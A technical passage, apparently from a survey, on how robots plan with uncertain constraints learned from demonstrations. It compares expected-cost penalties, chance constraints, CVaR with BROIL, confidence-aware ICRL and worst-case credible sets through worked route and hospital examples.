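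For hard bans, c̄ is the probability that each state is forbidden, which is BICRL's posterior mean. Methods that plan with a mean constraint as a cost therefore follow the expected-cost rule in effect. Correlations between bans don't affect this rule, so VICRL's independent distributions would be good enough if each one were accurate. However, rounding the mean to zeros and ones would spoil the result. In the three-route example, it would make A and B look perfectly safe, as the MAP estimate does.

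If the penalty is also uncertain and varies with the hypothesis, the robot has to average the product of penalty and ban across hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, a state is forbidden and violations have a penalty of 10. Under the second, the state is allowed and violations elsewhere have a penalty of 2. The expected penalty for entering the state is 5, but multiplying the average penalty, 6, by the probability of a ban, 0.5, gives only 3. According to the formula that Liu and colleagues give, BICRL's posterior mean averages the penalty and the ban separately, so it isn't enough to calculate the expected penalty.

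### How the choice depends on the stakes

In the three-route example, A is forbidden with probability 0.105 and B with probability 0.032, while C is certainly allowed. Subtracting the expected penalty from each reward gives these scores (computed from unrounded probabilities):

| Route | Reward | Score with κ = 6 | Score with κ = 40 | Score with κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | **9.37** | 5.82 | −0.45 |
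| B | 8 | 7.81 | **6.74** | 4.84 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |

The robot takes A if the penalty for a violation is 6, B if it is 40, and C if it is 100. The posterior is the same in all three cases, so the robot becomes more cautious only because the designer has set a higher penalty. It switches from A to B at a penalty of about 27, and from B to C at about 95.

In the hospital example, a robot that acts on the single best estimate goes through the ward. A robot that minimizes expected cost takes the atrium route for any penalty between about 5 and 83.

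With a budget of 0.05 instead of a fixed penalty, the best policy in the three-route example takes A on 25% of trips and B on the rest, for an average reward of 8.5. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) points out that the best policy for a constrained problem may have to randomise like this, while the problem with a fixed penalty always has an optimal policy that doesn't.

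The mixture meets its budget only on average over the hypotheses. If A is forbidden, the robot breaks the rule on at least a quarter of its trips for as long as it operates.

If the robot must settle on one route, there are some routes it would never choose under the penalty form, whatever the penalty. Suppose B earned 6 instead of 8. The robot would then choose A for penalties up to about 48 and C for higher ones, but never B. With a budget of 0.05, however, B would be the best single route.

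### What the average leaves out

The earlier route crosses ten cells, each forbidden with probability 1%, so the expected number of violations is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. If the cells are forbidden independently, the chance of at least one violation is 9.6%. If they are all forbidden or all allowed, perhaps because they belong to one ward, the chance is only 1%, but the robot then commits ten violations. The expected cost is 0.1 in both cases, so the rule treats them as equally good.

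Whether this is a defect depends on whether the harm grows with each violation. If every step in a forbidden cell disturbs another patient, the number of violations is the right measure. If the first step does all the damage, say by contaminating a sterile area, the independent case is almost ten times as bad.

The expected count does give an upper limit on the chance of any violation. For a count N that is never negative, Markov's inequality gives

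$$P(N\ge 1\mid D)\le \mathbb{E}[N\mid D].$$

The probability of a violation is at most the expected number of violations, because the number N is at least 1 whenever there is a violation. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes how control theorists use this inequality to replace a limit on the probability of violation, which is hard to handle directly, with a limit on the expected count. A robot that keeps the expected count below 0.05 also keeps the probability below 5%, however the violations are correlated.

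But the bound can be weak. It is nearly exact for the ten independent cells (10% against 9.6%) but ten times too high for the correlated ones, so a robot with a 5% limit would reject a route with a 1% risk. For 200 such cells the expected count is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Discounting weakens the bound further, because later violations count for less. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 contributes only 0.37, so the designer has to divide the discounted cost by 0.37 to get a valid bound over 100 steps.

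If a violation can happen only once per trajectory, the expected number of violations equals the probability of a violation, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) shows for a known set of unsafe states. A designer could get the same equality by counting only the first violation. But when the constraint is unknown, the expected cost of entering a second cell is then the probability that it is forbidden and the first was not. This depends on the path so far, so a single mean cost for each state is not enough.

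### When a penalty is the right measure

If κ correctly measures the harm and harms are additive, standard expected-utility reasoning supports the rule. Suppose a robot gives up 3 points of reward to avoid a 1% risk on one trip but won't give up 1 point to avoid the same risk on another. It could swap the two decisions and earn 2 more points at the same total risk. The expected-cost rule avoids this loss because it trades reward against risk at the same rate in every decision.

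The rule also minimises Bayesian regret, the average shortfall compared with a robot that knows the truth. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a one-line proof for unknown rewards, which also applies to unknown constraints because a penalised cost is a negative reward.

The designer doesn't always need a precise penalty, either. In the three-route example, any value from 27 to 95 leads to B.

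This is less reassuring for severe harms, because few people can say whether preventing an injury is worth 1,000 deliveries or 1,000,000. Large penalties also magnify errors in small probabilities. If a route is allowed in all of 1,000 independent posterior samples, the probability that it is banned could still be as high as about 0.3%. With a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalty could then be anywhere from 0 to 3 points, and the rewards of B and C differ by only 3 points.

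Like any penalty in the reward, κ also lets a large enough reward outweigh a prohibition. For example, if an urgent delivery triples all the rewards, the robot with κ = 40 switches from B to the riskier A.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are therefore the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements, though they accept them for soft preferences. They object partly on grounds of accountability, because lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning, while raising a budget openly relaxes the requirement. In their example of a neural network that had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero, finding an acceptable penalty took seven training runs. They suggest adjusting the penalty during training instead, raising it when the cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under budget.

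Their objection applies only partly to the budget form of the expected-cost rule. This form sets a level that others can check, but the level applies to an average over hypotheses, so a policy that meets it may still violate the true constraint.

Penalties also cause practical problems in training. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy safe when the unsafe states are known, but warns that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble. On the motorway benchmark, the method that added penalties directly to the reward had the fewest violations, but Liu and colleagues found that it drove much worse.

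Changing the size of the penalty may barely change how cautious the agent is. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested eight weights from 0.01 to 1 on a task where the agent had to avoid lava. When the weighted penalty went directly into the reward, the smallest weight already reduced visits to the lava almost as far as possible. A robot trained this way on expected cost might be as cautious about a trivial rule as about a serious one.

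### Averaging over which states are safe

A method from February 2026 takes a similar average without computing a posterior over constraints. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* introduced SafeQIL, in which a neural network estimates the probability d(s) that a state is like those in the demonstrations. The method treats this as the probability that the state is safe, and gives the agent the reward

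$$R(s,a)=d(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-d(s)\big)\log d(s).$$

The agent receives the task reward weighted by d, the estimated probability that the state is safe, plus a negative penalty weighted by 1 − d. For a task reward of 1, the total is 0.89 when d is 0.9, 0.15 when d is 0.5 and −1.97 when d is 0.1. The penalty depends only on d, so a designer cannot adjust it to reflect how serious a violation would be.

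Earlier methods multiplied the probabilities along a trajectory, so one unfamiliar step could give the whole trajectory a low probability. To avoid this, SafeQIL averages at each step, so an agent that has strayed can still gain by returning to familiar states. The method also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a similar demonstrated one.

Its developers tested it on four simulated tasks, each with 40 demonstrations by a person at a keyboard. The table compares it with VICRL and with an agent that ignores the constraints. Each entry gives the average reward, then the average safety cost:

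| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | No constraints | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push a box with a car | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained agent, but its cost stayed far above the human demonstrator's, which was zero. In both car tasks, its reward was negative. More demonstrations generally made SafeQIL worse, perhaps because the demonstrator's habits changed between recording sessions.

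Part of the problem may be that d measures how familiar a state is rather than whether it is allowed. Under d, a state that no expert had any reason to visit looks as dangerous as one that every expert went out of their way to avoid, whereas BICRL can distinguish the two.

### Learning on the job

All these calculations assume that the robot learns nothing while it acts. A *Bayes-optimal* policy can do much better. *Inferential Induction* (2020) defines it as the policy with the highest average value when the agent may adapt to what it sees. Suppose the robot will make 100 trips with a penalty of 40, and the porters object at once if it enters a forbidden route. Under the fixed rule, the robot takes B every time, for an expected total of 674. If it instead tries A once, then keeps using A if nobody objects and switches to C if someone does, its expected total is 944. Its actions now depend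 on which hypothesis is true, so the single mean cost no longer gives the right value, and finding the best such policy is much harder. This robot also has a 10% chance of learning the rule by breaking it, which would be unacceptable if the violation could injure someone.

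## Chance constraints and tail risk

Expected cost doesn't distinguish a 10% chance of one violation from a 1% chance of ten. Many safety requirements instead limit the probability that anything goes wrong. A chance constraint applies such a limit to the posterior. The robot solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(\pi\text{ satisfies }C\mid D\big)\ge 1-\delta ,$$

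where the tolerance δ is the largest acceptable probability of having a policy that breaks the true constraint. For a hard ban, a policy satisfies C if it never enters a forbidden state. For a soft constraint, its expected cost under C has to stay within the budget ε.

In the three-route example, the risk is 0.105 on A, 0.032 on B and zero on C. With a tolerance of 0.05 the robot takes B, and with 0.01 it takes C. It takes A only if the tolerance is at least 0.105. In the hospital, the robot takes the atrium route, which has a risk of 4%, when the tolerance is 5%, and goes around the building when the tolerance is 1%.

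Under this rule, a larger reward cannot justify a risk above the tolerance. When an urgent delivery tripled all the rewards, the expected-cost robot with a penalty of 40 switched from B to A, but a robot with a tolerance of 0.05 would stay on B. The drawback is that the rule ignores differences in risk below the tolerance. If one route earned 8.01 with a risk of 0.049 and another earned 8 with no risk, the robot would choose the first.

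### Uncertain constraints and random trips

A trip can break the rule because the robot is wrong about the constraint or because something random happens on the way. These risks add up differently over repeated trips. If B has a 3.2% chance of being forbidden, the chance of at least one violation is 3.2% whether the robot takes B once or 100 times, because either every trip breaks the rule or none does. If B were allowed but the robot had an independent 3.2% chance of skidding into a forbidden area on each trip, the chance of at least one violation in 100 trips would be 96%.

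Write q_C(π) for the probability that a single trip under policy π breaks constraint C. The probability that the next trip breaks the true constraint is then

$$\sum_C P(C\mid D)\,q_C(\pi).$$

Limiting this number is weaker than limiting the probability that the policy is unacceptable. The mixed policy from the previous section, which takes A on 25% of trips and B on the rest, has a 5% chance of breaking the rule on its next trip. But because it uses both routes, it will eventually break the rule if either is forbidden. The probability that at least one is forbidden is 12.3%, so the policy fails the chance constraint at a tolerance of 0.05.

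If the robot can skid, there may be no policy that is certain to avoid every forbidden state, even when the constraint is known. The designer then needs two tolerances, such as at least a 95% posterior probability that at most one trip in 1,000 breaks the rule.

### Limits per step and limits per route

Checking each step separately doesn't control the risk of a whole route. On the earlier ten-cell route, each cell's 1% risk is within a 5% limit, but if the cells are independent, the whole route has a 9.6% risk of failure.

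The simplest correction is to divide the tolerance by the number of steps. The probability that at least one step is forbidden is never more than the sum of the steps' probabilities, so a limit of 0.5% on each of ten steps keeps the route's risk at or below 5%. This union bound holds however the steps are correlated, but it can be very cautious. If the ten cells are either all open or all closed, with a 1% chance of being closed, the route's risk is only 1%, but every cell exceeds the 0.5% limit.

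With a joint posterior, the planner can calculate the route's risk directly. In their Gaussian-process work, Chou and colleagues build this calculation into a rapidly-exploring random tree, a planner that grows a tree of reachable states from the starting point by trying random extensions. For each new state, the planner does the following:

1. It takes the whole path from the start to the new state and computes the joint Gaussian distribution of the constraint function g at all the points on it.
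2. It computes the probability that g is zero or negative at every point, using the joint distribution.
3. It keeps the new state only if this probability is at least 1 − δ.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the points 2 and 3 metres from the contact point on the free side are permitted with probabilities 0.61 and 0.51. The probability that both are permitted would be 0.31 if they were independent, but is 0.42 with their correlation of 0.63. A planner that required only a probability of 0.5 at each point would accept a path through both, although that path has a 0.58 probability of breaking the constraint.

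With a required safety probability of 0.9, planning took about 3 minutes for the car and 90 seconds for the drone avoiding a tree. All five plans for the car and all six for the drone satisfied the true constraint. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the probabilities are right, since eleven independent plans, each safe with probability exactly 0.9, would all be safe 31% of the time.

In their earlier work on box-shaped obstacles, Chou and colleagues also plan with a chance constraint, because often no plan is safe under every constraint consistent with the demonstrations. An optimiser repeatedly finds and removes the largest box of parameter values that fits the demonstrations, until no such box is left. Together, these boxes contain every consistent constraint. The robot plans with the resulting posterior, then updates it and replans as its sensors reveal more about the obstacles.

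Limits on whole trajectories are hard to train for even when the constraint is known. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to limit the probability that a humanoid robot or a drone would leave a known safe set during an episode. Learning tended to stall when the training signal showed only whether the whole episode was safe, so they used a smoothed cost for each unsafe step, with a limit that keeps the expected number of unsafe steps below δ.

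Without discounting, this guarantees the episode limit by the union bound. For a 500-step episode with γ = 0.99, their formula makes the guarantee about 30 times weaker, so a nominal limit of 1% would guarantee only that the chance of a violation is at most about 30%. In simulation, the method broke the constraints much less often than ordinary training, and the learned policies then ran on the real robots without further training. An ordinary method with a well-chosen penalty did about as well on a squatting task, but the right penalty varied between tasks. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not meet all the conditions of the safety theorem.

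### Why the optimisation is hard

Suppose the tolerance in the three-route example is 0.11. Always taking A is acceptable because its risk is 0.105, and always taking B is acceptable too. But a robot that alternates between them breaks the rule if either route is forbidden, and the probability of that is 0.123, which is above the tolerance. Mixing two acceptable policies can therefore produce an unacceptable one, so the set of acceptable policies is not convex. This cannot happen under an expected-cost limit, because the expected cost of a mixture is a weighted average of the policies' expected costs.

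With posterior samples, the chance constraint requires the policy to satisfy at least a fraction 1 − δ of the sampled constraints. The planner must also choose which ones the policy may violate. With 100 samples and δ = 0.05, there are about 75 million ways to choose those five. Choosing a credible set before planning avoids this search but sacrifices some reward.

### How many samples a check needs

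Checking a given policy is much easier than finding the best one. Suppose a designer fixes a policy in advance and tests it against N independent samples from the posterior. Let p be the probability that the policy violates a randomly drawn constraint. The probability of seeing no violation is

$$(1-p)^N\le e^{-pN}.$$

If p were greater than ln(1/η)/N, this probability would be less than η. So if the policy passes every sample, the designer can conclude with confidence 1 − η that

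$$p\le\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{N}.$$

For η = 0.05, ln(1/η) is about 3, so 300 samples without a violation show that p is at most 1%, and 60 samples show that it is at most 5%.

A check that allows no violations can reject good policies. Route B meets a 5% tolerance, but it would pass such a check with 60 samples only about 15% of the time. With more samples, the check can allow some violations. If B violates the constraints in 32 of 1,000 samples, the exact binomial upper limit on its violation probability is about 4.3% at 95% confidence, so B passes.

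The bound requires independent samples, so 300 successive steps of an MCMC chain are not enough. It also covers only sampling error. The bound concerns the probability of a violation under the robot's posterior, and if that posterior is wrong, drawing more samples from it won't help.

### Choosing a policy with the same samples

The calculation changes if the designer uses the samples to choose the policy. Suppose there are 100 routes, each with a true risk of 2%. Each route passes 300 samples with probability 0.23%, so if their results are independent, at least one passes with probability 21%. When one does, a planner looking for a passing route will find it, and the designer will wrongly conclude that the route's risk is at most 1%.

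For K candidate policies, the probability that any policy with a risk above p passes is at most K e^{−pN}. Setting this equal to η gives the corrected bound

$$p\le\frac{\ln K+\ln(1/\eta)}{N}.$$

| How the designer chose the policy | Samples needed to show a risk of at most 1%, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Fixed before seeing the samples | 300 |
| From 1,000 candidates, using the same samples | 991 |
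| From all policies that assign one of eight moves to each cell of a 9-by-9 grid | about 17,100 |

The last row has 8⁸¹ policies, but the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of K. This correction does not work directly for neural-network policies because there are infinitely many of them. The designer can instead use one set of samples to find a policy and 300 new ones to check it. If that policy fails and the designer tries another, each attempt counts as a candidate, so five attempts need 461 samples per check.

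Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, avoid counting policies in a related problem. There the costs are known but the dynamics are not, and the constraint limits the probability that a trajectory's total discounted cost exceeds a threshold. They include the remaining cost budget b in the state. For a policy that takes action a in state s with budget b at step h, the probability q of exceeding the threshold follows from the next step:

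$$q(s,b,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;q\big(s',\,b-c_h(s,a),\,h+1\big).$$

Here c_h is the discounted cost of the step, and q is 1 once the budget is negative. The method rounds costs up and the initial budget down, so rounding can only make the answer more cautious. For each state and action, it collects sample transitions and builds a set of plausible transition probabilities. At every step of the recursion, it uses the member of the set that makes q largest. If each set contains the true probabilities, the result is valid for all policies simultaneously, including one chosen after seeing the data.

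In a test on a simulated power grid with a battery, the discounted total of line overloads could exceed a set level with probability at most 15%. With 5,000 transitions per state and action, the method selected the best policy in its class in all 60 trials. An alternative that used Markov's inequality to replace the chance constraint with an expected-cost limit earned about 0.2% less, even with known dynamics. When the alternative had to learn the dynamics, it found no acceptable policy with 10,000 transitions or fewer.

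The guarantee assumes a planner that can solve the resulting optimisation problem, which may be very hard. Lu and Yi also give a version that trains a policy directly and checks it on new trajectories. If the policy fails the check, the algorithm reports that the problem is unresolved.

When the constraint is unknown, a robot could run the same recursion once for each posterior sample and average the results. Averaging the costs first would not work, because it loses the correlations between cells.

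### The average of the worst cases

A chance constraint limits the probability that a policy is unacceptable, but not how bad the violations are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for both. Let X be the cost of a policy under a hypothesis drawn from the posterior. CVaR at level δ is the average of X over the worst fraction δ of the posterior. If a hypothesis straddles the boundary of that fraction, only the part of its probability that falls inside is counted.

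Papers differ on which tail they average. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the lowest values because its outcomes are rewards, whereas the worst costs are the highest.

Tail-risk methods also differ in what they treat as random. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) computes the policy's average return under each candidate environment, then averages over the worst candidates, so the tail represents uncertainty about the environment. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), the policy maximises reward subject to a CVaR limit on a given cost. That limit protects against unlucky outcomes under a known constraint, but not against being wrong about the constraint.

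A limit on CVaR implies a chance constraint. If X exceeds ε with probability δ or more, then every case in the worst fraction δ exceeds ε, and so does the average of those cases, which is the CVaR at level δ. A policy whose CVaR is at most ε therefore exceeds the budget ε with probability less than δ.

The converse is false, as the two versions of the ten-cell route show:

| Ten cells, each forbidden with probability 1% | Expected violations | Chance of any violation | Average violations in the worst 5% |
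|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 | 9.6% | 1.09 |
| All open or all closed | 0.1 | 1% | 2 |

If the limit is one violation, the second version exceeds it with a probability of 1%. It therefore satisfies a chance constraint with a 5% tolerance, but its CVaR of 2 is over the limit. The route with correlated cells has a lower chance of any violation than the route with independent cells, but a higher CVaR.

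For a hard ban, CVaR adds little to an expected-cost limit. To keep the probability of any violation below δ, the designer can require an average of less than one violation in the worst fraction δ of the hypotheses. When this holds, that fraction contains every hypothesis with violations, so CVaR is the expected number of violations divided by δ, and the requirement is the same as keeping the expected number below δ. CVaR is more useful when violations differ in severity or the budget is above zero.

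### Optimising CVaR with BROIL

CVaR is also easier to optimise than a chance constraint. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) introduced BROIL, a method for planning with a posterior over rewards, in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. They point out that optimising the value at risk (the threshold of the worst fraction) is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known for the general case, but optimising CVaR is a linear program.

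The program's variables are the expected discounted numbers of times ρ(s, a) that the policy takes action a in state s. For posterior samples R₁, …, R_N of the reward, with probabilities pᵢ, the policy's return under sample i is linear in these variables:

$$G_i=\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,R_i(s,a).$$

BROIL then solves

$$\max_{\rho\ge 0,\;\sigma}\;\; w\sum_i p_i G_i+(1-w)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{\delta}\sum_i p_i\,\max(0,\sigma-G_i)\Big).$$

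The flow into each state must equal the flow out, as in ordinary planning. When σ takes its best value, at the edge of the worst fraction δ of returns, the expression in brackets equals the average return in that fraction. Replacing the maximum for each sample with an extra variable keeps the whole problem linear. The weight w balances the average return against this tail average, so BROIL maximises only the average return when w = 1 and only the tail average when w = 0. Dividing ρ(s, a) by its total over all actions in state s gives the probability of taking action a in that state.

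Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a factory machine with four stages of ageing. Leaving an old machine alone was usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. With 2,000 sampled rewards and the tail set to the worst 1%, the policy that maximised the average return never replaced any parts. The policy that considered only the tail always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the two stages before it. Policies that gave weight to both the average and the tail greatly improved the tail for a small loss in average return.

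In a grid world, a demonstration avoided red cells but didn't show how bad they were. With w = 0, BROIL still took a shortcut through one red cell, because the white cells might be bad too and a longer route would cross more of them. It avoided red cells completely in a version that measured returns relative to the demonstrator's. Whether a cell is risky therefore depends on the baseline as well as on the posterior.

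Both versions of BROIL had better tail performance than two earlier methods. This comparison scored policies under the posterior itself, so it shows that the optimisation works but not whether the posterior is accurate. BROIL solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

A designer could use BROIL for unknown constraints by subtracting a penalty for each violation from the nominal reward. In the three-route example with a penalty of 6, a tail of 5% and w = 0, the results are:

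| Policy | Average return in the worst 5% | Probability that the policy uses a forbidden route |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4.00 | 10.5% |
| Always B | 4.21 | 3.2% |
| Always C | 5.00 | 0% |
| Half A, half B | **5.24** | 12.3% |

BROIL selects the policy that alternates between A and B. If only one of them is forbidden, which is much more likely than both, the robot incurs the penalty on only half its trips. This diversification is sensible if the harm is proportional to the number of violations, but it is wrong for a strict ban, because alternating is the most likely of the four policies to break the rule. A larger penalty would make BROIL choose C here, but enough reward could still outweigh a violation.

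### A confidence level for each trajectory

Subramanian and colleagues build the desired confidence level into the learned constraint before planning. Their method, confidence-aware ICRL (CA-ICRL), gives each trajectory τ a permissibility φ(τ) between 0 and 1, which they suggest thinking of as the share of people who would judge the trajectory safe. A neural network compares the trajectory with every expert demonstration and turns the comparisons into fractional counts for and against the trajectory, which determine a Beta distribution over φ(τ).

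For a confidence level of 1 − δ, the method uses the δ-quantile φ*(τ) of this distribution, which satisfies

$$P\big(\phi(\tau)\ge\phi^*(\tau)\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The constraint based on φ* is then, with the chosen confidence, at least as strict as the true one. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, but their quantiles at 90% confidence are 0.63 and 0.75. The distribution based on less evidence gives the stricter constraint, and the constraint relaxes as more demonstrations arrive. At 30% confidence, the quantile for Beta(8, 2) is 0.88, which is more permissive than the mean.

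Training repeats three steps:

1. A constrained reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy under the current φ*.
2. The network's weights change to make the demonstrations more probable under the maximum-entropy model, with φ* in place of the yes-or-no constraint. Trajectories from an earlier policy, reweighted to match the current constraint, provide an estimate of the partition function's gradient.
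3. The method recomputes φ* at the chosen confidence level.

The Beta quantile has no closed form, so the method looks it up in a table with steps of 0.001 and estimates its gradient by finite differences. Comparing every policy trajectory with every demonstration is slow, and the robot experiments took an average of 80 hours on two graphics processors.

Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on the same seven robot and motorway tasks as VICRL. At 70% confidence, the violation rate during training fell below 30% for every robot except the pendulum, where the reward for moving the wrong way is high and all the methods performed poorly. CA-ICRL still had fewer violations there than the other methods. On the motorway it improved both safety and reward.

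They then trained the walking robot with 150 demonstrations at confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. As expected, higher confidence reduced both violations and reward. They found that levels of 70% to 80% gave the best balance in their tasks. *DIAL* (2025) gives designers similar control by learning a distribution of constraints shared by several tasks and adjusting the risk level for each new task.

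### Confidence is not a violation rate

The confidence level is the probability that the learned constraint is strict enough. This differs from the violation rate, which is the share of the policy's trajectories that break the true constraint. Subramanian and colleagues conflate the two when they treat a violation rate below 30% as confirmation of 70% confidence.

Suppose the learned constraint is too lax in every training run, and the resulting policy breaks the true constraint on 25% of its trips. The violation rate is below 30%, but the correct confidence level would have been zero because the constraint was never strict enough. Another method could learn a strict enough constraint in 70% of training runs and break the true constraint on every trip in the other 30%. Its 70% confidence level would be right, but a user who got a policy from one of the bad runs would see a violation rate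 of 100%.

Training may also fail to make the policy satisfy the learned constraint perfectly. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that the policy will obey the true constraint.

They also measured calibration on 250 permitted and 250 forbidden trajectories, comparing the predicted probability that a trajectory is permitted with how often the prediction is right. CA-ICRL was better calibrated than VICRL for four robots and about as well calibrated for the pendulum. Testing the confidence level itself would require a coverage test with many simulated experts, counting how often the learned constraint was at least as strict as the true one.

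Even if a confidence level is correct for each trajectory, it isn't guaranteed to hold for a policy that uses many of them. In the three-route example, suppose the tolerance is 11% and the robot checks each route separately. Routes A and B both pass, so the robot may use either on any trip. If it uses both, the probability that its policy breaks the rule is 12.3%, which exceeds the tolerance.

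## Worst-case policies over a credible set

A chance constraint is hard to optimise because the planner must decide which hypotheses its policy may violate. A worst-case policy avoids that search. The designer first fixes a credible set 𝒮, whose hypotheses have a total posterior probability of at least 1 − δ, and the robot then looks for the best policy that satisfies all of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } C\in\mathcal{S},$$

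where J_C(π) is the expected cost of the policy under hypothesis C. The usual way to build 𝒮 is to add hypotheses from the most probable down until they reach the required total.

With strict bans, the robot must avoid every state that any hypothesis in the set forbids, so it can merge the hypotheses into one map of forbidden states and plan as if that map were certain. With a budget above zero, planning on a small problem is still a linear program, with one extra constraint for each hypothesis. Mixing two acceptable policies always gives another acceptable policy, whereas under a chance constraint it may not.

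In the hospital, the 95% set contains the laboratory and the ward, so the robot takes the atrium route. The 99% set contains all three areas, and the robot goes around the building.

### The guarantee and its converse

A worst-case policy also meets the chance constraint. If π satisfies every hypothesis in 𝒮, then it satisfies the true constraint whenever the true constraint is in 𝒮, so

$$P(\pi\text{ satisfies }C\mid D)\;\ge\;P(C\in\mathcal{S}\mid D)\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

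The converse fails if the designer fixes the set beforehand. In the three-route example, the posterior is 0.877 for no ban, 0.092 for a ban on A only, 0.019 for a ban on B only and 0.013 for both. The two rules then choose as follows:

| Level 1 − δ | Most probable hypotheses that reach it | Worst-case rule | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | nothing forbidden | A | A |
| 88% | nothing forbidden, only A forbidden | B | A |
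| 95% | nothing forbidden, only A forbidden | B | B |
| 99% | all four | C | C |

The chance constraint and the worst-case policy disagree at 88%. Route A has a risk of 0.105, which is within the tolerance of 0.12, so the chance constraint allows it. But "nothing forbidden" has a probability just under 88%, so the credible set also includes the next hypothesis on the list, under which A is forbidden. A different set, containing "nothing forbidden" and "only B forbidden", has a probability of 89.6% and would leave A open.

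If a policy meets the chance constraint, the hypotheses it satisfies form a credible set, and the policy is a worst-case policy for that set. The chance-constrained optimum is therefore the best worst-case policy over all credible sets. The worst-case rule loses reward only because the designer picks the set without knowing which routes will earn the robot the most reward.

The rule also does not use probabilities once the set is fixed. A hypothesis with a probability of 1% restricts the robot as much as one with 50% if both are in the set, and a hypothesis just outside the set has no effect, however harmful a violation would be.

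### How the sets grow

The loss is small in the three-route example but can be total on a larger map. Suppose there are 50 cells, each forbidden independently with probability 1%. The hypothesis that nothing is forbidden has probability 0.605, and each of the 50 hypotheses that forbid exactly one cell has probability 0.006. These 51 hypotheses have a total probability of 0.911, so the 95% set contains all of them and some hypotheses that forbid two cells. At least one hypothesis in the set forbids each cell, so the robot may not enter any of them. A chance constraint with the same tolerance would let it cross any five cells, with a 4.9% risk that at least one is forbidden.

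When δ is zero, the set contains every constraint that fits the data. CoCoRL uses this extreme case and accepts only mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours. The paper that introduced it, *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, shows that without further assumptions, no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe.

More evidence can rule out hypotheses without giving the robot any more space to move in. In 2018, Chou and colleagues counted the sets of forbidden cells that fitted four demonstrations on a grid. They found 256 using only the demonstrations, and 3 when they also used the better trajectories that the expert had not taken. The hypothesis that every unvisited cell is forbidden is still among the three, because it would explain any detour. A robot that has to satisfy all three must therefore avoid exactly the same cells as one that has to satisfy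 all 256. Only a prior that makes it improbable that so many cells are forbidden can exclude that hypothesis from a credible set.

### Choosing the set together with the plan

Chou and colleagues reduce this caution with their 2020 planner, which chooses the credible set and the trajectory at the same time. It looks for non-overlapping boxes of constraint parameters such that

- the trajectory is safe for every parameter value in every box, and
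- the boxes together hold at least 1 − δ of the posterior.

Any solution provably meets the chance constraint, but it may not be the best plan that does, because the planner considers only sets made of a limited number of boxes. The exact version also needs simple dynamics and a simple posterior, such as a uniform one. For harder problems, the planner uses a finite sample of constraints and loses the guarantee.

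The robot can choose the safest available plan or the one with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of being safe. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a maze after five demonstrations that revealed where the obstacles were but little about their size. The drone used the ratio rule and a laser sensor that let it replan on the way, and its average cost was 1.28. A planner that accepted only plans guaranteed to be safe had a cost of 6.29, and one that explored optimistically had a cost of 5.51.

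In another simulation, the drone carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size, and no plan of the permitted length satisfied every consistent constraint. The safest plan, with replanning, averaged 0.54 violations. A planner that sampled constraints and enforced them until no plan was left averaged 1.30, and one that avoided only states that were certain to be unsafe averaged 9.10.

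Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints in both comparisons from the robot's own posterior, so the results are evidence that the planner works, but not that the posterior is accurate. In a third experiment, a robot arm moving around a shelf bumped into a box that was missing from its model. No single box could explain both the demonstrations and the contact, so the method added a second box to its hypotheses, and the arm finished the task.

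### Protecting only the policy that the robot will use

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, explain why credible sets are too large in a related problem, where the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. Their agent plans against the worst transition probabilities in an ambiguity set, a set of distributions that it treats as possible. A standard ambiguity set for one state and action contains every distribution p that is close enough to the observed frequencies p̄:

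$$\|p-\bar p\|_1\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{N_sN_a2^{N_s}}{\delta}} .$$

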